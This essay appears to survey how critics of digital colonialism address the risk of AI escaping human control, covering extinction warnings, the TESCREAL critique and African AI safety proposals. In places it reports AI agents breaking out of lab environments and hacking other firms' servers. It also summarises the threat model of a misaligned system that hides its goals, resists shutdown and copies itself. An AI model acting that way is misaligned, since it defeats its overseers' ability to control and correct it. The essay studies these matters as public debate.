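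Mohamed and colleagues also discuss the specification problem, a form of misalignment. Suppose the invented West African ministry wants a model that pays every eligible family, but the developer trains it to agree with past decisions. If clerks used to turn away mothers who spoke a minority language, the model may learn to do the same. An engineer would try to correct the training target, while Mohamed and colleagues would also ask who chose it and whether any of those mothers had a say.

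The paper does not consider a system that resists correction. It calls for communities to have ways to "contest, redress and reverse technological interventions". This is close to the idea of human control, but a community can only use its right to reverse a system if somebody is able to reverse it. Two of the three authors worked at DeepMind, which may be why they knew the technical research better than most critics of digital colonialism did.

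Timing explains much less about the later texts. The slides for Ricaurte Quijano's talk are dated 13 May 2023, when the public argument was already under way. In another talk for the Goethe-Institut, the South African speaker Pelonomi Moiloa described people "going a little bit crazy about AGI" because of ChatGPT. Salami submitted the paper on 28 November 2023, a few weeks after the Bletchley summit, and revised it the following February. The paper covers the Kenyan workers who moderated content for ChatGPT, and Salami thanks the program for helping to structure the draft.

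### AI as a product with no will of its own

Couldry is also sceptical because of how AI works. In the 2025 interview, Alves and Morato asked what is at stake when people accept the dominant story about AI, and Couldry replied that AI is "probabilistic prediction based on patterns found across vast datasets", with human workers labelling and checking the data. Couldry therefore regards "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term. In Couldry's view, people who accept the term start to undervalue human intelligence and overvalue what very large-scale prediction can do, and the companies that own the infrastructure benefit from both mistakes. Couldry accepts that such prediction is useful as a support for human knowledge.

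Couldry doesn't say that AI could never escape human control. But products don't usually do so, and someone who thinks of AI as a prediction product with a misleading name is therefore unlikely to ask whether it might.

A system that fits this description could still escape human control. A model that predicts the next step in a task can also take that step if someone connects it to a bank account or a server. The AI agents that got out of internal environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked into other companies were also making probabilistic predictions. Control depends on what a system does and whether people can stop it, and we can't determine either by calling it intelligent or unintelligent.

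Birhane makes a similar argument for a different purpose. Birhane wants Africans to reject the belief that AI has "God-like power" and learns independently of its makers, because that belief makes it hard to challenge the people selling AI. "People create, control, and are responsible for any system", Birhane writes, and most of those people are white, middle-class men from the Global North.

That sentence makes a moral claim and a factual one. The moral claim, that people are responsible for the systems they build, seems right even if they lose control of one. The owners of a chemical plant are responsible for a gas leak they can't stop. The factual claim, that people control any system, reasonably described the credit-scoring and surveillance software Birhane was writing about. It is much less reliable as a general rule about AI, and Birhane's case against the companies doesn't depend on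 it.

Other critics of digital colonialism allow algorithms some independence. *Algorithmic assemblages of power* (Ricaurte Quijano, 2025) treats AI as an arrangement of software, people, institutions and natural resources, whose parts have "different types and levels of agency". Following other scholars, Ricaurte Quijano describes the action of algorithms as semi-autonomous. The article opens with the Costa Rican calypso singer Walter Ferguson, whose song "Computer" tells how officials took away the singer's pension because a computer wrongly showed that the singer had a lot of money and property. Ferguson knew about the error but had no way to get the decision reversed.

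Ferguson's officials could have overruled the computer but chose to agree with it, so this is not loss of control in the safety researchers' sense. It looks more like the passive form of losing control, in which people gradually hand decisions to machines. Ricaurte Quijano holds governments, legislators and companies responsible for such harm, even though the algorithm has some agency. A theory of digital colonialism can therefore account for systems that act partly on their own without excusing the people who deploy them.

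### Other harms first

Some of these authors may have left out the risk because they consider other harms more serious. In the 2023 talk, Ricaurte Quijano says unlimited consumption is already destroying the planet. AI adds to the damage through the minerals, energy and water it needs, and Ricaurte Quijano says the processes behind it are "causing physical death of people". The talk includes a picture of a protest against a planned data centre in Chile. It also compares the carbon emissions of the richest 1% of people with those of the poorest half of the world, who emit less than half as much.

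In this account, AI does harm while doing what its owners want. Ricaurte Quijano calls the dominant kind of AI a tool that helps consolidate a "capitalist, colonial and patriarchal world model". If that is correct, making the tool more obedient would not help the people it harms, and might make their situation worse. This is probably the main reason a critic might be uninterested in research on controlling AI, and a critic can accept it without having any view about whether AI could escape.

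Couldry also worries that commercial social media will leave people unable to cooperate against a catastrophe, but that catastrophe is climate change, not AI escaping human control. He told Alves and Morato that dealing with the climate emergency will take more political solidarity than people can build on today's platforms.

The African texts are mostly about smaller harms that people can document. Birhane warns that Kenya's biometric identity scheme could leave some ethnic and religious minorities stateless, because enrolment requires papers that they have long struggled to get. Salami reports that some Kenyan content moderators working for an American contractor earned as little as $1.50 an hour. Salami also counts 36 African countries with data protection laws, only 26 of which have an authority to enforce them. The paper's recommendations are for African policymakers, who can do something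 about a missing authority this year but have no obvious way to make a model in California safer. That may be why Salami leaves out the risk of losing control of AI.

None of these authors compares present harms with the chance of extinction, however, so it would be wrong to cite Birhane, Salami or Ricaurte Quijano's talk as evidence that critics from the South have weighed the danger and rejected it. Other critics have openly dismissed the danger, and their arguments should be considered separately.

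### Control over people and control over machines

The critics often write about control, but they usually mean one group's control over another. Birhane says that technology companies dominate Africa through "control of digital ecosystems and infrastructure". In 2016, for example, Facebook announced that it was making a population density map of most of the continent from satellite images. Birhane argues that by doing so the company gave itself authority over what counts as knowledge about where Africans live.

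Salami warns that dependence on Western technology results in "losing control over digital infrastructure and data". Safety researchers use almost the same phrase, but Salami's concern is that Huawei, Google or Facebook will have the control. Couldry similarly told Alves and Morato that the United States under President Trump wants control over the main infrastructures of knowledge production, and praised Brazil's President Lula for refusing to accept this. At a panel reported in CITAP's *AI governance for the majority world*, Narayanamoorthy proposed judging the digital divide by who controls design and data rather than by who has access.

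In all these cases, one side gains whatever control the other loses, whereas nobody would gain the control lost if an AI system escaped human control. This difference in meaning probably explains more of the silence than the other three reasons do. It applies to texts from before and after 2023, and to authors who disagree about how much agency algorithms have.

Word searches are also unreliable because these texts use terms like "align" and "out of control" in other senses. Salami says that digital projects should "align with national interests", which has nothing to do with AI alignment. In the *Data Grab* interview, Couldry and Mejias told D’Alton that the social media system has "spiralled out of control". They were describing how platforms split the public into separate communities to make advertising easier. The platforms rewarded personalised content because it got more responses from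 users, and this also ended up rewarding sensational misinformation and encouraging addiction.

That account is more relevant to AI safety than Couldry and Mejias suggest. The companies set a target, and the system met it in ways that caused damage the companies had not originally planned. An AI safety researcher would call this a specification problem. The companies still have not lost control in the strict sense, because they could change what their platforms reward if they were willing to earn less.

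### Loss of control in an African safety agenda

Segun and colleagues knew the safety literature and wrote for people who work in it. Most of the paper's 25 authors are at African institutions. One of the 25, Scott Timcke, also helped sort African stories about AI into eight frames. They count "existential risks" among the subjects of AI safety, define alignment much as other safety researchers do, and mention that AI may behave deceptively as it becomes more capable. They also distinguish immediate risks from remote ones that could be catastrophic. Of the four explanations for silence, only the different meaning of "control" might fully fit them.

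Segun and colleagues take their three categories of risk (malicious use, malfunction and systemic risks) from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which they call the gold standard in the field. The report places loss of control under malfunction, with reliability and bias. Segun and colleagues keep reliability and bias there but move loss of control to malicious use, under the heading "Risks of militarization, abuse and loss of control".

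The text under that heading is mostly about weapons and the people who might misuse them. Segun and colleagues worry about accidental civilian deaths from autonomous drones and about the lack of rules for lethal autonomous weapons, which the African Union has also raised. Armed groups have attacked military bases in Nigeria and Mali, and might hijack AI-enabled equipment. Segun and colleagues say the Russian mercenary company Wagner uses AI systems in Africa without oversight. Boko Haram, Al-Shabaab and other groups could use open-source AI to spread propaganda and hide their identities. If a group hijacked an army's equipment, the army would lose control of it, but the hijackers could still direct it.

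Segun and colleagues don't explain why they moved the term. A government in the Sahel has good reason to worry more about stolen drones than about drones that no one can control, and the paper is meant to describe risks as Africans face them. But the two problems need different remedies. Better guards and tighter export rules would make a drone harder to steal, but they wouldn't help with a system that has learned the wrong objective. That problem would require testing the system before deployment.

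The part on malfunction doesn't discuss AI escaping human control, though it would have been the natural place to do so. It covers models that make mistakes in mathematics or rely on Western data, power cuts that interrupt medical diagnosis, and facial recognition that had an error rate of 34.7% for dark-skinned women and 0.8% for light-skinned men. Segun and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 report on "agentic misalignment", which is about how AI models could become insider threats, acting against the organisations that use them. But they cite it only to support a remark that current language models are unlikely to overcome their reliability problems, and the main text doesn't say what the report is about.

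In discussing foreign influence, Segun and colleagues also classify dependence on American and Chinese companies as malicious use. They cite a 2020 report, which China denied, that Chinese hackers had taken footage from cameras at the African Union's headquarters. Some dependence does involve spying, but a ministry can also become dependent on a cloud company that has no hostile plans, so systemic risk seems a better category.

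Few African countries were doing much about any of these risks when the data was collected. Segun and colleagues report that 11 of the 41 states measured (26.8%) showed concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The figure comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, which gathered evidence between November 2021 and November 2023, so it misses later work such as South Africa's 2024 policy framework. The measure is also generous, because work by a single university or charity could have been enough for a country to count. Researchers looked for government rules, government action or work by organisations outside government, and counted a country if they found any one of these, but only Kenya had evidence of all three.

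One of the clearest statements about control in Segun and colleagues' paper also comes from Kenya's Digital Masterplan. By their summary, the plan requires assurance that AI systems operate "in a controlled, well-defined, and well-understood manner" before they are widely deployed. This means control over the machine, whoever owns it, and the requirement appears in a national plan for digital development that has little to do with fears of extinction.

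The paper ends with a five-point plan. Segun and colleagues want governments to base AI policy on the human rights of the people most exposed to harm, and to teach the public about AI. They propose an early warning system, tested in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly African Union forum with an initial mandate of at least ten years. The forum could negotiate with technology companies for the whole continent. They also propose an African AI Safety Institute. Kenya belongs to the international network of these institutes, but no African country had its own.

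The early warning system would look for deepfakes, disinformation and attempts to manipulate opinion. It would probably miss an AI agent that was copying itself or hiding its behaviour, because it wouldn't be designed to detect either. The forum's members could choose to discuss loss of control, since its proposed annual report would cover emerging risks of any kind.

Of the plan's parts, the institute could do the most about loss of control. Segun and colleagues want it to study large-scale risks and to evaluate both frontier models and AI made in Africa. Its evaluations of frontier models could look for abilities that would let a system escape control, although the paper does not specifically ask for this. Such evaluations need a lot of computing power, and Segun and colleagues report that Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers. The institute might therefore have to rent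 computers from the companies whose models it tests, even though it is meant to give Africans an independent view of foreign AI.

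## The case that extinction warnings are a colonial distraction

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned of a high chance that AI would escape human control and cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction in the next decade at more than 10%. Seymour (2026) replied in *The extinction pitch* that such warnings distract people from the damage AI is already doing.

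This is the only article that Richard Seymour, a writer based in Britain, has published in the pan-African magazine Africa Is a Country. Jacobin had published the essay in the United States two days earlier as *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), and Truthdig later republished it as *Discipline and Punish* (2026). Seymour's argument is mostly about the AI industry's interests, which is probably why the essay suited American readers as well as African ones.

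The distraction argument consists of four separate arguments: that extinction warnings draw attention away from present harm, that they serve the firms that issue them, that they let a few people in rich countries define "humanity" and its priorities, and that they credit software with goals it lacks. A person can accept one and reject the rest. Only the argument about who defines humanity depends on a claim about colonialism. Critics can also frame the argument about present harm in colonial terms, and any critic of the AI industry could make the other two.

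### Attention to present harm

Regulators, journalists and donors have limited time and money, and AI is already harming people who have little power to make anyone notice. If extinction warnings take up time and money that would otherwise go to these people, the warnings leave them worse off, even when the person giving them is sincere. Suppose the invented West African ministry has two officials working on AI, and a foreign donor pays both of them to study frontier risk. Then nobody is left to find out why the model keeps rejecting rural mothers. Critics who argue this way conclude that governments and the press should give less attention to extinction warnings and more to present harm.

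Timnit Gebru, an Ethiopian-born computer scientist, lost a job at Google after raising concerns about large language models. At a 2023 Truthdig event, *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru recalled that CNN had asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, about those concerns. Gebru said Hinton called them minuscule compared with his own. Gebru also described a Kenyan who had filtered ChatGPT's outputs for five months and said he lost his family because of the effect on his mental state. Meanwhile, OpenAI was announcing a large group to work on aligning future AI. Hinton's remark shows how one influential scientist ranked the two kinds of risk, but not whether money or attention moved from one to the other.

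Critics often make this argument without mentioning colonialism. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) finds it suspicious that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for slower AI development just as Americans were uniting against data centres and AI in classrooms. Lennard thinks it hardly matters whether the executives believe what they say, because talk of extinction is "a highly convenient way to not address" harm people already know about. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) likewise complains that the constant focus on the end of the world has made things worse.

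Meredith Whittaker, who was pushing for limits on Google's military work before she left the company, adds a premise about whose lives count. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes a passage in which she says AI already threatens low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe. She argues that waiting for a threat that also reaches "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that the others don't matter until then. Her argument is about privilege in general and applies as much to a warehouse worker in New Jersey as to a content moderator in Nairobi.

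Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a Māori researcher, put the argument in openly colonial terms at Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), an online panel. Kereopa-Yorke said that people in the AI safety movement treat digital spaces as *terra nullius*, land belonging to nobody, the legal fiction Britain used to take Australia. On this view, peoples who lost their land to outsiders with a grand plan are now losing water and power to a new plan made by outsiders. Kereopa-Yorke told the panel that 16 Pacific nations face rising seas while AI facilities use up to 6% of the water in some districts, but did not name the districts. "We say AI safety is about controlling present damage", Kereopa-Yorke said.

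The colonial version of the argument explains why the people who bear the harm might distrust anyone who asks them to be patient. But extinction warnings don't change how much water a data centre uses, so a critic who blames them for that water use has to show that the warnings help to get data centres built.

### The firms' interest in extinction

Seymour tries to supply that link with "criti-hype", a term coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". A firm gains when investors believe its product will be extraordinarily powerful, and anyone who warns that the product could kill everyone implies that it will be. Many of the people who give these warnings run AI firms or work for them, so on this view outsiders should treat the warnings like any other sales pitch. Jacobin made the same point in a picture caption, saying that a machine that could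 destroy humanity is also worth a huge share of society's resources.

The danger also gives the firms a reason to keep building. People ask why anyone would work on a technology with a 10% chance of killing everyone. Seymour says that for people inside the industry "the risk is the justification", because if careful developers stop, reckless ones will carry on. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, similarly criticizes technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can protect humanity from it. A government that accepts this story has a reason to help the firms that call themselves careful, and perhaps to let them write the rules.

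The critics' main evidence is the amount of money involved. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* reports that Anthropic raised $30 billion, at a valuation of $380 billion, 17 days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay on the dangers of AI. By September, Seymour was citing a valuation of $965 billion. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defined artificial general intelligence as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. That definition is good evidence that the companies can talk about AGI as a commercial target while describing it to the public as a turning point in history.

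The valuations are weaker evidence. They show that warnings of extinction haven't ruined Anthropic, but investors may have valued the company for its sales and ignored the warnings. Lennard mentions that AI stocks fell during the September warnings, which would be surprising if the warnings were a sales pitch, at least in the short run.

At the Truthdig event, Gebru said that Elon Musk predicts an apocalypse whenever somebody else controls the leading AI company. Musk did so after Google bought DeepMind, and then helped to found OpenAI. In 2023, when Microsoft was investing heavily in OpenAI, Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and later announced a new AI company, xAI. Gebru recalled that the announcement came the day after the letter. It came more than three months later, but Musk had incorporated xAI about two weeks before the letter appeared. This suggests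 that Musk's warnings don't reliably show what he thinks people should stop doing.

Critics can make the argument from interest without accusing anyone of lying. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, and a company can profit from an employee's honest fear. But that profit doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. It gives outsiders a reason to want evidence from people with no stake in the companies, as it would in any industry.

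Torres, a philosopher who has worked closely with Gebru, disagrees with part of this explanation. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) says that the main AI companies were founded to bring about a technological utopia, and that profit became important only after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Even Seymour notes that fear of extinction was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015, long before it had a product to sell. Commercial interest may explain why companies repeat the warnings now, but it does not explain well why people came to believe them.

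This argument does not depend on colonialism. A critic could add that most of the profits go to American shareholders, but the reasoning would be the same if every AI company were Ghanaian.

### Who speaks for humanity

People who warn of extinction speak for all humanity, so somebody has to decide what humanity is and what would be worst to lose. Some critics say that a small group of wealthy people, mostly in the United States and Britain, made these decisions without consulting anyone else. They add that the group's ideas come from traditions that ranked some people above others. They conclude that governments should not accept this group's priorities as humanity's.

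Gebru and Torres developed the best-known version of this argument in a 2024 paper on what they call the "TESCREAL bundle". The acronym stands for seven overlapping ideologies, which Torres explained at the Truthdig event.

| Ideology | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance the human body and mind radically |
| Extropianism | The first organised transhumanist movement, which grew up in the early 1990s |
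| Singularitarianism | AI will improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence |
| Cosmism | People should colonise space and eventually re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | People should train themselves to reason as well as possible |
| Effective altruism | People should work out how to do the most good and then do it |
| Longtermism | The value of what people do now depends mostly on its effects in the far future |

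According to Jaiswal's summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres trace the bundle back to eugenics. Early eugenicists tried to improve the "human stock" by controlling who had children, and some later developed transhumanism. Gebru and Torres say the old prejudices survive among today's believers, for instance in a preoccupation with IQ and support for Charles Murray, whose work the pair regard as scientific racism. Billionaires sympathetic to these ideas have given the movement tens of billions of dollars, and Gebru and Torres argue that this money has driven much AGI research. They call utopia and apocalypse "two sides of the same coin" because the same people promise that AGI will solve every problem and warn that it may kill everyone.

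Longtermist estimates of the future population can determine priorities in the present. Torres cited an estimate that 10⁵⁸ people could live in the future, compared with 1.3 billion people now in multidimensional poverty, a measure that covers more than low income. On a simple head count, cutting the chance of extinction by about one part in 10⁴⁹ would matter as much as rescuing all 1.3 billion, so reducing extinction risk would take priority over any present harm. Torres also quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called the worst disasters of the past "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

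This is a serious objection to longtermism, but many extinction warnings don't depend on longtermism. Even someone who cared nothing for future generations would have reason to worry if Hubinger's estimate is right, because it implies a more than one in ten chance that AI will kill everyone now alive within a decade, including the Kenyans who filter ChatGPT's outputs.

The definition of existential risk is also in dispute. Bostrom's 2002 definition covers the destruction of intelligent life that began on Earth and any permanent, drastic loss of its potential. Torres says the term essentially means any event that would prevent a "cosmic posthuman utopia". Bostrom's definition is wider than that, but much depends on what "potential" includes. If people lived well on Earth for another million years but never left it or altered their bodies, most people would probably call that a success, but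 someone who shared the vision Torres describes could call it an existential catastrophe. The critics are most persuasive here, since a few philosophers should not decide for everyone whether such a future counts as a success.

The TESCREAL critique is about eugenics, and other authors supply more of the colonial premise. Ahmed's *The white saviour industrial complex and global AI governance* compares AI governance to Western charity that casts outsiders as rescuers and ignores what local people can do for themselves. Ahmed says that scholars in the Global North have more money and better networks, so they choose the research questions, and their governments then export the answers as "golden standards". Ahmed adds that funders in South Africa often accept members of a privileged minority as the voice of Africans. Ahmed does not discuss extinction, but Gebru applies the same idea to it. Gebru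 told the Truthdig audience that the founding of OpenAI to save humanity was "Saviorism by this really homogeneous group of people".

Colonial governments also claimed to act for the good of people they had not consulted. Kereopa-Yorke made this connection at the Brookings panel, saying that "the very idea of safety has been colonized" and asking "Safety for whom?" Kereopa-Yorke said that Indigenous peoples have experience of encountering radically different technology, but that nobody asks for their view. Gebru asked why the answer to longtermism had to come from Western philosophy, when many peoples have long planned for future generations by looking after nature.

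Maia Levy Daniel, who spoke about Latin America at the same Brookings panel, offered more modest support. Levy Daniel said that Spanish may have no perfect translation of "AI safety". (The usual word, *seguridad*, also means "security".) Companies abroad develop most of the AI systems that Latin America uses, and the region's bills mostly deal with bias, transparency, privacy and human oversight. The bills show that lawmakers have chosen different priorities, but Levy Daniel did not call extinction warnings a distraction.

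The argument about humanity has two main weaknesses. The first is that its account of the people involved may be too simple. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative about such a loosely connected set of beliefs. At the Truthdig event, Gebru acknowledged that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists to warn of extinction, had not belonged to the bundle, but suggested that people within it had influenced them. Some researchers in the Global South have also chosen to work on frontier AI. At the Brookings panel, Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, which works on AI safety in Africa, defined AI safety as preventing harm to society from frontier systems.

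The other weakness is that an idea's origins can't show whether AI could escape human control. If Gebru and Torres are right about eugenics, people should be wary of letting this group choose humanity's future, but they would still need to find out whether the group is right about the danger.

### Software without goals

Seymour does address the danger directly by attacking the theory behind it. In Seymour's summary, a misaligned system hides its unintended goal until it can act on it. The system then develops other goals that would help it achieve the first, such as staying switched on, preventing changes to its objectives and gathering resources. Eventually it might copy itself to other computers and take over military systems or biological laboratories.

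Seymour objects to the word "goal". A large language model is a fixed mathematical function with no inner life and no existence between uses. It has goals only in the sense that a thermostat does, because people built it for a purpose. Researchers may describe it as wanting something if that helps them predict what it will do, which philosophers call taking the "intentional stance". But Seymour argues that such a "goal" is only a regular pattern in the output, and that a pattern can't cause anything, let alone produce new goals. In this account, people who fear a rebellious AI have mistaken their own description of the model for something inside it that causes what it does.

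The argument is a useful warning against concluding too quickly that a model that behaves as if it wants something will do anything to get it. The model may behave that way only in the situations researchers have tested. But a faulty thermostat can overheat a building without wanting anything, so the comparison with a thermostat is no more reassuring than Couldry's description of AI as prediction.

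Describing a model as a fixed function also leaves out the software around it. Seymour explains that a "harness" lets a language model act as an autonomous coding agent. OpenAI's models were using one, Seymour says, when they broke into the servers of the AI firm Hugging Face in 2026, and Seymour regards the break-in as a case of models doing what they had been told to do. A harness can save a model's notes and call the model thousands of times in a row, so the two together can pursue a task for days even if the model itself does not change. An agent rewarded in training for finishing tasks might learn to get around obstacles, including an attempt to stop it, without having an inner life.

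This argument belongs to computer science and the philosophy of mind, and its truth doesn't depend on colonial history. Critics of digital colonialism can use it when a company talks about intelligent machines to avoid blame. Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres accuse companies of escaping responsibility for exploited workers and deceived users by presenting AI systems as humanlike. Birhane made a similar point in 2020 about the belief that AI has godlike power. A court can fairly reject "the AI did it" as an excuse and still order the company to prove that it can shut the AI down.

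### Dangers the critics accept

The critics disagree among themselves about how dangerous advanced AI is. Seymour calls malevolent superintelligence a "fantasy", while Torres believes that the AI companies could cause human extinction by succeeding. If a company builds a superintelligence that faithfully pursues the utopia Torres describes, posthumans will probably replace our species. Torres therefore thinks that aligning AI with these aims would cause the extinction that AI researchers usually hope alignment will prevent. A better method for making AI obey its makers would reduce the danger Hubinger fears, but it could make the extinction Torres fears more likely.

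The TESCREAL paper also includes a warning about safety that is separate from its argument about eugenics. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, Gebru and Torres say that "undefined systems like 'AGI' cannot be appropriately tested for safety". Engineers can test a program that reads X-rays by giving it X-rays, but no list of tests would be complete for a system that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore want developers to build systems with a clear and limited purpose.

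If they are right, developers should stop trying to build AGI, and some people who fear extinction agree. The two camps still disagree about what governments should do first. When asked at the Truthdig event which policies to support instead of a pause, Gebru listed protection for exploited and displaced workers, controls on the use of people's data, and action on synthetic text, border surveillance and false arrests caused by facial recognition.

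Other critics make smaller concessions. Marcus accepts that AI poses "many real risks". Kereopa-Yorke told the Brookings panel that the AI safety movement had failed, but "not because its goals aren't important". Marie-Therese Png, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on decolonial AI, had joined in calling the safety of AGI a critical issue. Treating the distraction argument as a claim that AI is harmless would therefore be unfair.

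### Payal Arora on fear as a privilege

Payal Arora also puts dread aside, but for a reason that many critics of digital colonialism would reject. "Fear is a privilege", Arora told Abdelsattar. Arora says many people in the West feel they have a lot to lose, while people in much of the Global South have recently seen technology improve their lives. Mobile data in India used to be prohibitively expensive and is now among the cheapest in the world, which has brought millions of people online. Arora concludes that Western anxiety reflects Western circumstances, and that policies based on it would prevent experiments that might benefit other people.

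Arora's examples are people whom writers on dependence tend to describe as victims. Venezuelan refugees on the Brazilian border use AI tools to run small online businesses. Single mothers in the Philippines make short AI-generated films while their children sleep, and Indigenous artists in Ecuador use new images to retrain AI that stereotypes them. The most important question about AI for these people may be whether they can afford it.

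Unlike Kereopa-Yorke, Arora thinks that calling this colonisation is an oversimplification. Arora accepts that the big technology companies have too much wealth and have behaved unethically with people's data. But Arora, like Slobodian, points out that colonialism relied on local elites, and thinks that today's companies likewise work with governments that hold their own people back. Arora says many Africans welcome the companies for laying undersea cables that African governments never paid for. Arora also expects cheaper Chinese and open-source models to spread power more widely. Arora has advised Google, and in the interview offers no survey to support the claim about what Africans think.

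Fear isn't always a privilege. The Pacific islanders Kereopa-Yorke described are among the people Arora wants to defend, and they fear losing their land to the sea. Being poor also doesn't make anyone safer from an AI system that nobody can stop. Arora did not tell Abdelsattar that such a system is impossible, and the "rational optimism" Arora recommended includes awareness of the risks. Many women stay offline because of deepfake pornography and abuse, and Arora calls even this reluctance a rational response to an unsafe environment.

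## The case for defining catastrophe from Southern experience

Some critics of digital colonialism want to keep the word "catastrophe" and change what it refers to. They often agree that extinction warnings distract people from present harm. But they also think AI is already causing harm in poorer countries that deserves to be called catastrophic, and that researchers have defined the term so narrowly that they miss it.

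### Existential for whom

In *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, Singh and Vale argue that AI exposes people in the South to dangers "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to a hostile superintelligence. An existential risk usually means a risk to humanity as a whole, but Singh and Vale look for "existentially adverse outcomes", which can happen when several ordinary pressures act together on people with little protection. Whether a threat is existential then depends partly on who faces it. For example, a drought that would raise food prices in France could starve a district in Somalia.

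They describe military, economic and environmental dangers. Rich countries develop autonomous weapons, and armies use them mostly in the Middle East and Africa. Companies that moved call centres to countries such as the Philippines may replace the workers with chatbots, in places where the state offers little help to people who lose their jobs. Mining for AI hardware and dumping old electronics do the most damage where environmental agencies have the least money.

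The examples show that AI can do more harm to people with less protection, but they don't show that the harms are equivalent in magnitude. The call-centre evidence is a forecast that companies would use bots 35% of the time by the end of 2021, up from less than 10% before the pandemic, and it doesn't measure how many families lost their income. The claim about moral significance is easier to defend, since the survival of the species doesn't help a family that can't eat.

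Singh and Vale's best argument uses Nick Bostrom's own category of "flawed realization", an existential catastrophe in which humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". They say this should include a future in which humanity avoids hostile superintelligence, or even gets the helpful kind, but causes ecological collapse and widespread misery among vulnerable people in the process.

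*The Invisibility Hypothesis* (Lechuga López and Lara, 2026) describes a similar future. In its best case, artificial general intelligence gives everyone access to knowledge and essential services, wherever they live. In its worst case, it makes people who are already marginalised "functionally irrelevant" to global systems. If machines could supply everything a country used to sell, foreign companies would have no reason to bargain with its workers. This loss of bargaining power might be permanent even if every machine obeyed its owner.

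### Worlds that have already ended

People who warn about the end of the world usually place it in the future. Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020), in *Worlding beyond ‘the’ ‘end’ of ‘the world’*, ask whose world these warnings are about. They examine popular and influential writing on human extinction and global catastrophe, and conclude that its real aim is to secure "white futures". They prefer the futures imagined by Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour.

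For many peoples, colonisation brought mass death, the loss of their land and the destruction of their institutions. A speaker on a University of Oxford podcast (2026) says that Indigenous peoples have "lived through an end of sorts", including genocide and attempts at extinction. *The End of the World, for Whom?*, by someone who works in the climate justice movement, describes the writer's family and colleagues as having grown up out of "shattered post-apocalyptic worlds".

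The usual thresholds exclude such events. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people, and existential only if humanity could never recover its full potential. The death of everyone in Nigeria would not meet even the catastrophic threshold. CAPAS, a centre at Heidelberg University that studies ideas of apocalypse, objects that Bostrom's scheme treats genocides as catastrophes but not as existential risks. It calls this kind of analysis "unnecessarily callous".

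Existential risk researchers have already proposed a definition that would help. *An Anthology of Global Risk* quotes the philosopher Adrian Currie, who describes an existential risk as "a threat to some thing's existence". Anyone using this definition has to name the thing, which could be a species, a civilisation or a single people. By this definition, colonisation was an existential catastrophe for many peoples, even though it did not threaten the whole human species.

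Human extinction would still differ from these earlier endings because it would leave no survivors. People who survived colonisation have kept languages alive, recovered some land and raised children. Extinction would end their peoples along with all others, so anyone who values Indigenous futures has a reason to prevent it. The same point limits Mitchell and Chaudhury's criticism, because even if some writers care mainly about white people's futures, the disaster they describe would kill everyone.

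The argument works better against the idea that the end of a world is unprecedented. If worlds have ended before, the descendants of people who lived through it may know things about survival that AI researchers don't.

### A threshold for severe AI risk in Africa

Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) make a more practical proposal in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*. Several of them work for the ILINA Program, and Cecil Abungu has argued elsewhere that Southern countries should care about highly capable AI. The paper proposes that developers test frontier models for dangers that tests designed in rich countries would miss. For instance, only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity, yet in January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

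Ireri and colleagues define a severe AI risk as one that could cause "critical harm", and set their own threshold for it.

| Who set the threshold | Deaths or serious injuries | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| California (SB-53) | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| New York (RAISE Act) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
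| Ireri and colleagues | Thousands over months, or hundreds within weeks | 5% of a country's GDP |

The numbers of deaths are based on recent African disasters. Attacks in the Ethiopian town of Axum in November 2020 killed hundreds of civilians in about 24 hours. Violence after Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election killed at least 3,000 people in five months.

They illustrate the economic threshold with a hypothetical disaster that costs $200 billion. In Britain, this would be about 6% of annual output, and the government could pay for most of it from its reserves and borrow the rest. In Kenya, it would be more than 150%, and recovery would probably take decades and an international bailout. A threshold of hundreds of billions is therefore useless to Kenya, because a disaster could ruin the country long before reaching it. For São Tomé and Príncipe, which has the smallest economy in Africa, 5% of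 annual output is only about $41 million.

A relative threshold would also correct the American bias in Apollo Research's scale. But Ireri and colleagues adjust only the threshold for financial losses to the size of the country. Three thousand deaths would therefore count the same in São Tomé and Príncipe, where they would be more than 1% of the population, as in Nigeria, where they would be roughly one person in 80,000.

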